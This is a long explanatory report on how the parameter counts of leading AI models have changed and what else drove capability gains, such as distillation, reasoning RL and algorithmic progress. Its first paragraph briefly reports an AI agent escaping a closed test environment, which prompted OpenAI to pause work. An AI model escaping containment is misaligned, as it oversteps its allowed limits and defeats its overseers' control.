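The proposal for limits is harder to judge. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost", and shared rules would put its rivals at a similar disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so Altman committed himself to little by endorsing it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points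 out that Altman runs one of the biggest AI companies and could do something about the pace himself.

Altman's statements against his own commercial interest deserve the most weight. He told an audience that the technology OpenAI sells won't reach general intelligence through growth alone, and he listed what a new flagship model lacked just before its launch. Both times, he said that something other than size was missing.

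## Have the leading models kept growing since GPT-4?

After GPT-4, the leading models became much smaller and then grew again. By late 2024 the best models on sale probably had between a tenth and a quarter of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters. In 2026 the largest model with a published size has 2.8 trillion, and some closed models are rumoured to have about 10 trillion. But most of the added parameters are inactive on any one token, and the biggest open models of 2026 still have fewer active parameters than GPT-3.

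OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so it again matters whether a figure is published, reported or estimated.

### How outsiders estimate a closed model's size

In December 2024, Erdil noted that the two best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, with published sizes of 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both are dense and smaller than GPT-3, yet they beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. For closed models, he estimated about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

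These estimates rely on the fact that bigger models are slower or more expensive to run, since the chips must read every active parameter from memory for each token. Any customer can see how fast a model writes and what it costs:

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
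| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

To convert the price into chip time, Erdil assumed that an hour on one of Nvidia's H200 chips costs $3. At that rate, $10 per million tokens covers the cost only if each chip produces at least 83 tokens a second across all its users, whereas at GPT-4's price 14 a second would be enough. A company can get more tokens out of a chip by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off for GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it to find the lowest possible price for each size at each speed. Erdil allowed for a profit margin and looked for a copy that could comfortably write more than 100 tokens a second for each user at OpenAI's price. The copy that fit was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters.

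The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. A very efficient company might just break even serving a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. But Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and he noticed that the model hardly slowed down on prompts of 100,000 tokens, so he estimated that it was much smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil says the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The error could be larger, because the method starts from GPT-4's leaked size and assumes that newer models also have about 16% of their parameters active. Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, has 104 billion active parameters. At GPT-4's proportions, it would have about 670 billion in total, but it has 2.8 trillion, more than four times as many. Thompson, who compiles size estimates for hundreds of models, warns that when he writes "2T" he means roughly 1 trillion to 3 trillion.

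Even so, GPT-4o was so much faster and cheaper than GPT-4 that it almost certainly used far fewer parameters per token.

### Why smaller models made sense

According to Erdil, until GPT-4 developers chose the model size that would reach a given level of ability with the least training compute. Then ChatGPT attracted far more users than they had planned for, and the cost of answering them began to matter as much as the cost of training.

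DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected version of its scaling law, a model half the size would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text. Training the smaller model would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. It would therefore use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. 100 million people using 4,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in about a week. Meta made this kind of choice when it kept Llama at 70 billion parameters from version 2 to version 3 and trained version 3 on much more text.

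Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, which means training it to match a larger model. The simplest way is to train the small model on text the large one writes. A developer with full access to the large model can also use the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the token itself. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the models companies trained may have shrunk less than the ones they sold.

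Reasoning models made speed even more valuable, since they may write ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for each problem in a difficult mathematics competition. That takes over three minutes at 100 tokens a second and about 17 minutes at 20 tokens a second.

Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training a model as large as people had expected would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

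### A thousand times GPT-1, but smaller than GPT-3

OpenAI did publish the size of one of its smaller models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b, almost exactly a thousand times as many as GPT-1 had. Each layer has 128 experts, and a router selects four of them for each token, so only 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time, about three times as many as GPT-2 had in total.

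| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion (published) | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 117 billion (published) |
| Active parameters | 175 billion (published) | 280 billion (reported) | 5.1 billion (published) |
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | 90% |

The model has two-thirds of GPT-3's parameters and scores more than twice as high on MMLU. It also beats GPT-4, which reportedly uses 55 times as many parameters on each token. OpenAI didn't make up for the small size with an enormous training run, either. The run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed and standard training precision, that would deliver about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of GPT-4's reported total, and real runs get much less than full speed.

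The contrast is sharper in mathematics. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, whose top scorers qualify for a harder competition, the AIME. gpt-oss-120b answered 96% of the 2024 AIME questions correctly without tools.

The MMLU comparison somewhat favors gpt-oss-120b. The test had been public for five years by then, so its questions were more likely to have leaked into the training text. The model also reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 chose an option immediately. With reasoning effort set to low, its MMLU score falls to 86%, level with GPT-4, and its AIME score falls to 56%. The parameters are the same in both settings, so a parameter count doesn't show which of two models is better unless they also had similar training and similar time to reason.

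Size still matters within the gpt-oss family. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. It scores 92% on the AIME, nearly matching the larger model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scores 72% to the larger model's 80%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on tasks that need knowledge to its size.

### Open models pass GPT-4

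By 2026, several open-weight models had as many total parameters as GPT-4, or nearly as many. The figures below are published, except those for GPT-4.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, reported) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
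| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are Chinese companies, and Mistral is French. Moonshot's K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Before Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, one outside estimate put K3's active parameters at 50 billion, less than half the true number. Moonshot's earlier model, K2, had a third as many active parameters as K3, as Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter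 text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 chips.

Developers are adding parameters again, but they now spread them over far more experts. K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but only 60% as many active ones.

The amount of training text has also grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training the Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the Flash model on 32 trillion. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter for Pro and 2,500 for Flash, compared with the 20 recommended for a dense model under Chinchilla's law. By the usual formula, pretraining Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the reported figure for GPT-4.

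The base version of DeepSeek's Flash beats the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks with less than half as many parameters, so better design and training can outweigh a large difference in size. Flash also does about as well as Pro on reasoning if it is given more thinking time, but it does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve using tools over many steps. Pro has nearly six times as many total parameters and almost four times as many active ones, but about the same amount of training text, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that size still helps with knowledge and with the hardest tasks.

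### How chip memory limits size

A mixture of experts has to keep all its experts in memory and exchange data between chips at every layer, so it runs best on a group of chips with very fast connections between them. In 2023 the standard group was a server with eight H100 chips. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips in one rack, and each chip has more memory.

Suppose a company stores each parameter in half a byte, as DeepSeek does for V4's experts, and sets aside half the memory for other data, mainly what the model keeps about the earlier tokens in each conversation. Then a system with one terabyte of memory has room for a trillion parameters:

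| System | Memory | Parameters that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | 0.64 terabytes | 0.64 trillion |
| Server with eight H200 chips | 1.1 terabytes | 1.1 trillion |
| Rack of 72 GB200 chips | 14 terabytes | 14 trillion |
| Rack of 72 GB300 chips | 20 terabytes | 20 trillion |

Companies can run a larger model by putting different layers on different systems, but each token must then pass through all the systems in turn, which slows the answer down. That was tolerable for GPT-4 in 2023, when users only needed text at reading speed, but it is a serious drawback for a reasoning model. Nvidia says a GB200 rack can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at more than 150 tokens a second for each user, with 30 times the performance per watt of H200 chips at similar speeds. Nvidia has an interest in the comparison because it sells the racks, but one would expect a large gain given the memory figures.

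The racks began to arrive in 2025, but the leading companies did not have enough of them for widely used models until 2026. From then on, a model with 10 trillion parameters could fit in a single rack.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, combined the memory limit with a guess that the largest training runs behind the models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That much compute would suit a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters. With eight total parameters for each active one, the model would again have about 10 trillion in total.

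In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the news, Nesov cut his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion. He assumes eight total parameters for each active one, so his estimate of the total fell from 5.2 trillion to 3.6 trillion. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

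Anthropic's disclosure limits the number of active parameters much more tightly than the total. If a model with 10 trillion parameters had an eighth of them active, 10²⁶ operations would be enough for only 11 training tokens per active parameter, which is far too few. With K3's share of active parameters, the same number of operations would be enough for about 120. A very sparse model with 10 trillion parameters is therefore possible with this much compute, though nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic built one.

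### Rumours and estimates for the newest closed models

Among the heads of the leading American AI companies, only Elon Musk gives out parameter counts. In November 2025 he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). He planned to release it in early 2026. But in July 2026 his company released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the company's smartest model yet, so Grok 5 was late.

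The two best-known claims of 10 trillion parameters have much weaker support. One is about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traces it to an article on the website Geeky Gadgets and finds no announcement or paper from Anthropic. The other is about a model that OpenAI reportedly calls Bel and plans as a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成！参数高达10万亿* (2026) that OpenAI had finished pretraining it. The hardware argument makes such a size plausible, but someone could easily have used the same argument to invent the figure.

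Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to measure closed models by how many obscure facts they know. A model can't work out the year in which a minor university opened, so it has to store the answer. If about 500 years are plausible, the answer takes about 9 bits, and a network can hold only a limited number of bits per parameter. Li put 1,400 questions to 89 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line:

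score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

A closed model's score then gives an estimate of its size. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the estimate was 9.7 trillion parameters. But a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimate. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, a score that is 0.05 too high makes the model look 2.2 times as large as it is.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two such errors. First, Li deducted points for wrong answers, but his code raised any negative average to zero, although he wrote in the paper that it didn't. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so scores seemed to rise more slowly with size and a high score implied an enormous model. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. After correcting both errors, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated that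 GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, but they don't trust that figure much either. Li's original method also produced two estimates for Grok 4.20, 110 billion parameters when it answered immediately and 540 billion when it reasoned first, although the network was the same.

| Closed model | Total parameters | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion or 720 billion | Estimated, from speed and price or from Li's questions |
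| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 400 billion | Estimated, from speed and price |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Published, in a remark by Musk |
| Claude Opus 4 models (2025–26) | 3.6 trillion | Estimated, from compute and price |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 1.5 trillion or 9.7 trillion | Estimated, from Li's questions with and without corrections |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | 10 trillion | Reported, with no known source |
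| Bel (unreleased) | 10 trillion | Reported, with no known source |
| Grok 5 (planned) | 6 trillion | Published, in a remark by Musk |

One of Li's findings held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. Among open models of the same size, recall of obscure facts did not improve between 2023 and April 2026, while scores on tests such as MMLU rose, often dramatically. Total parameters also predicted recall much better than active parameters did. Developers have learned to get more reasoning out of a given number of parameters, but they still seem to need more parameters to store more facts.

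Open models offer another clue to the size of closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If K3 can come that close with 2.8 trillion parameters, a closed model doesn't need 10 trillion to lead. But an open model may have come that close partly by learning from a larger closed model's answers, in which case its size is weak evidence of the closed model's size.

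The consultancy Omdia doubts that there has been much growth. It calculates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. That rate depends heavily on the starting point, because Google had already built an experimental mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters by 2021. Omdia's analysis came out before K3, but even with the return to growth, the largest published size is still less than twice a record set five years ago.

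### Erdil's forecasts, two years on

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He had GPT-5 and Claude 4 in mind, but their sizes are secret, so nobody outside the companies can check the forecast. Grok 3 is larger than GPT-4 if Musk's figure is right, and so are the larger Claude 4 models if Nesov's figure is right. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model on its release in February 2025, but didn't give a parameter count. The leading open models of 2025, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, were still much smaller than GPT-4. Erdil was right that models would stop shrinking, but he may have been early about when most of them would pass GPT-4 in size.

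He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters, so a tenfold increase would mean 30 trillion by 2028. Even the rumoured sizes are only about a third of that, so this forecast is on track, with more than a year left.

Erdil thought companies could already serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, but only at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens a second. He guessed most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Every size in the table for 2026, whether published, estimated or rumoured, falls within that range.

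## What besides size has made models more capable?

The best models of late 2024 outperformed GPT-4 despite being smaller, so something other than size had improved them. Developers had learned to train models on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, to let models reason at length before answering, and to use better data and algorithms to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Human ratings mostly made models easier to use, while the other changes raised test scores as much as many times more compute would have.

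### When people preferred a model a hundredth of the size

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so it might respond to a request for a recipe with a list of other requests. In 2022 OpenAI addressed this problem with InstructGPT, which it trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, the model answers new prompts, and training makes it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

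OpenAI applied this method to models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's design, to produce InstructGPT. Hired raters then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples, so part of InstructGPT's advantage was that it could identify the task without them.

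A rater can prefer a model's answer because it does what the prompt asked, even if the model knows less and reasons worse. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested a narrower ability, measuring how often models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the full GPT-3 and 35.6% for the full InstructGPT. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested whether models could infer an instruction from a few examples of it being followed. The largest InstructGPT reached at least three-quarters of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, but smaller InstructGPT models had no clear advantage over the original GPT-3 models of the same size.

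InstructGPT shows that a small model can be more useful than a large one, but this doesn't mean the small model is more capable. GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exam questions were almost the same before and after post-training, which suggests that post-training did little to make it more capable.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

Human ratings are slow to collect, and a rater may like an answer that is wrong. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer instead. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with such checks to build its reasoning models, o1 (2024) and o3 (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in much more detail when it released R1 in January 2025.

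DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned from rewards without imitating worked solutions. It got one reward for a correct final answer or for code that ran properly, and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The algorithm also rescales these weights by how much the scores vary. Habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking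 a result, become more common without anyone demonstrating them to the model.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so when DeepSeek built R1, it added rounds of imitation training and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward reduced accuracy somewhat, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

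The benchmark results below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the index scores from Epoch AI.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 9.3% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 32.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 49.9% | 75.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 133 | 140 | 129 | 143 |

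V3 and R1 have the same base model and number of parameters, so size explains none of R1's gain. R1 gained much less on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, than on mathematics or programming. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is less certain because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, though oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives almost identical pretraining losses for them.

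### Better training or longer answers?

R1 also generates far more tokens per answer than V3, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the extra computation at answer time. The difference matters because a developer pays for training once but for long answers every time someone uses the model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that most of the recent gains came from longer answers. If that is right, further gains of this kind will make models even more expensive to use.

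There is good evidence that using more computation to answer a question makes models more capable. More reasoning effort greatly raised gpt-oss-120b's AIME score. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%, with no further training, when DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

The main reply to Ord is that a model has to learn how to use a long answer. R1-Zero's base model was free to write long answers before its reinforcement learning, but it scored only 15.6%. Post-training can also help a model that doesn't reason at length. In March 2025 DeepSeek kept V3's base model but changed its post-training, and V3's index score rose from 133 to 137. That is more than half of R1's gain, although both scores have margins of error of several points.

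There is probably no single correct percentage for each cause. Extra time helps an untrained model little and a trained one a great deal, so the share credited to training depends on whether one adds the training or the time first. Ord's point about cost holds either way.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To see how much these methods added across the field, one needs a measure that covers weak and strong models alike. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this formula:

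score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*slope* × (*ability* − *difficulty*)))

Each model gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models' scores connect the tests they took.

To set the formula's scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which implies WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The published index (ECI) rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit of ability about 24 ECI points.

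Models differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. Claude models do better on programming than the formula predicts and worse on a test that uses images. The benchmarks also emphasize mathematics and reasoning, so the index may overrate models that developers have trained heavily on those subjects.

### Fourteen points a year instead of six

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning models and the record-setting models without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year, and the other rises by 6. The record for models without reasoning went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the record for reasoning models went from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

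Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so this comparison is partly between periods. The steeper line also includes the effects of better data, larger training runs and anything else that changed after early 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first versions of o1 came out, which suggests that the data can't show very precisely when progress sped up.

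Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speedup. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. The first three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It is therefore unclear whether abilities that are harder to check, many of which are part of general intelligence, improved as quickly.

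### How fast does training get cheaper?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given score falls. The term is a little misleading, since it normally includes better data as well as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues used the formula

*ability* = *k* × ln(*training compute*) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which has several sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

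The plausible range is 1 to 50, mainly because *k* is so uncertain. One Llama generation alone gives a factor of 4, and another gives 20.

The same value of *k* also converts other gains into training compute. Ten times the training compute, used in the same way, adds about 9 ECI points. R1's lead over V3 is therefore equivalent to using about five times the training compute, and o1's lead over GPT-4o to using about thirty times. With the lowest and highest values of *k*, the first multiple ranges from 4 to 10 and the second from about 20 to 130.

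Other estimates of annual progress differ widely, largely because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and the model size fixed and finds a factor of 1.6 per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how the least training compute anyone has used to reach a given score falls over time, and finds a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Catching up takes much less compute than advancing the frontier, because the first company to reach a score may have used compute wastefully, and its followers know that the score is possible and can distil from its model.

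In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 and gives 10 as a personal guess.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Leading models, leaving out distilled ones |
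| Epoch AI newsletter | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training; a guess |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catching up with scores others have reached |

Small models show more concretely where the savings come from. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from 2026, roughly divides this saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better training text. These factors multiply to the right total but are guesses. They still make it plausible that data mattered at least as much as algorithms. The essay puts the gain from core algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, at no more than about tenfold.

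### Savings that appear only in large training runs

Algorithmic progress is a poor argument against scaling if much of the compute it saves is saved only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing one modern feature at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. An influential earlier estimate had put the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold saving, and others from the published literature for less than another tenfold.

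They found much of the missing saving by comparing transformers with the older LSTMs at different scales. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the total saving is 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text accounts for 3.7. The gain from the transformer kept growing for years after its invention simply because developers trained bigger models.

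On this account, a company that stopped increasing its training compute would also lose much of what others measure as algorithmic progress. But the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a quarter of GPT-1's size, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out post-training and better data. Ho's newsletter notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data explains more easily than scale.

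### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold less than five times GPT-4's reported total. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

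The ECI allows a rough check of this claim. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.8 was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It scores 158, 32 points more than GPT-4. At the rate Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, five times GPT-4's compute would account for only 6 or 7 of those points. The other 25 or so would have to come from better methods and data, reinforcement learning and longer answers. This probably understates the role of compute, because the training total leaves out the computation used to produce answers and any used for experiments.

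Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But McCandlish also used Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to argue that regulation should start at 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

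According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 150 on the ECI, 12 points more than GPT-4.5.

### Why the base model still matters

Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model attempts a problem 16 times and always fails, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%. A stronger base model can therefore learn from harder problems.

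DeepSeek's experiments with small models support this. Fine-tuning them on R1's reasoning worked better than training them directly with the same reinforcement learning. The small models could learn good reasoning from examples but were worse at developing it through trial and error.

Some of the latest gains may also come from a return to larger training runs. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, names more training compute as a likely factor in the model's unusually large advance. It cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, whereas most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶. If the guess is right, Anthropic combined better methods with more compute.

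However, a small base model can also be strong. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, about 2% of GPT-4's reported total, and only 3 billion of them are active. It scores 145 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 138 for GPT-4.5, though Alibaba may have distilled it from a larger model.

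## Does better text prediction still make models more capable?

Developers can still make a model more capable by improving its text prediction. They can also make it more capable while its predictions stay about the same, and OpenAI made most of its progress that way in 2024 and 2025. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, and from the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

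### GPT-4.5 and a bigger pretraining run

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a direct test of bigger pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes two ways to improve a model, scaling up pretraining and teaching the model to reason, and presents GPT-4.5 as an example of the first. OpenAI's system card (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, calls it the company's largest language model. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 answers without reasoning first, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the bigger pretraining run achieved. OpenAI also compared it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

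| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

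GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests and solved four times as many AIME problems. o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics, science and SWE-Bench. But it was far worse at recalling facts, because reasoning does little to help a model answer when it hasn't stored the fact.

GPT-4.5 answered 37% of the factual questions wrong, and GPT-4o answered 62% wrong. Both models hardly ever declined to answer, since their right and wrong answers add up to almost 100%. The reasoning model o1 declined about 9% of the questions. GPT-4.5 made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o because it knew more, and it was no better at recognizing what it didn't know.

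METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. Its time horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-4. That improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than those of about 2 minutes. GPT-4.5 also did worse in METR's tests than an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil estimated has about 400 billion parameters. METR used software designed for o1, which may have disadvantaged GPT-4.5.

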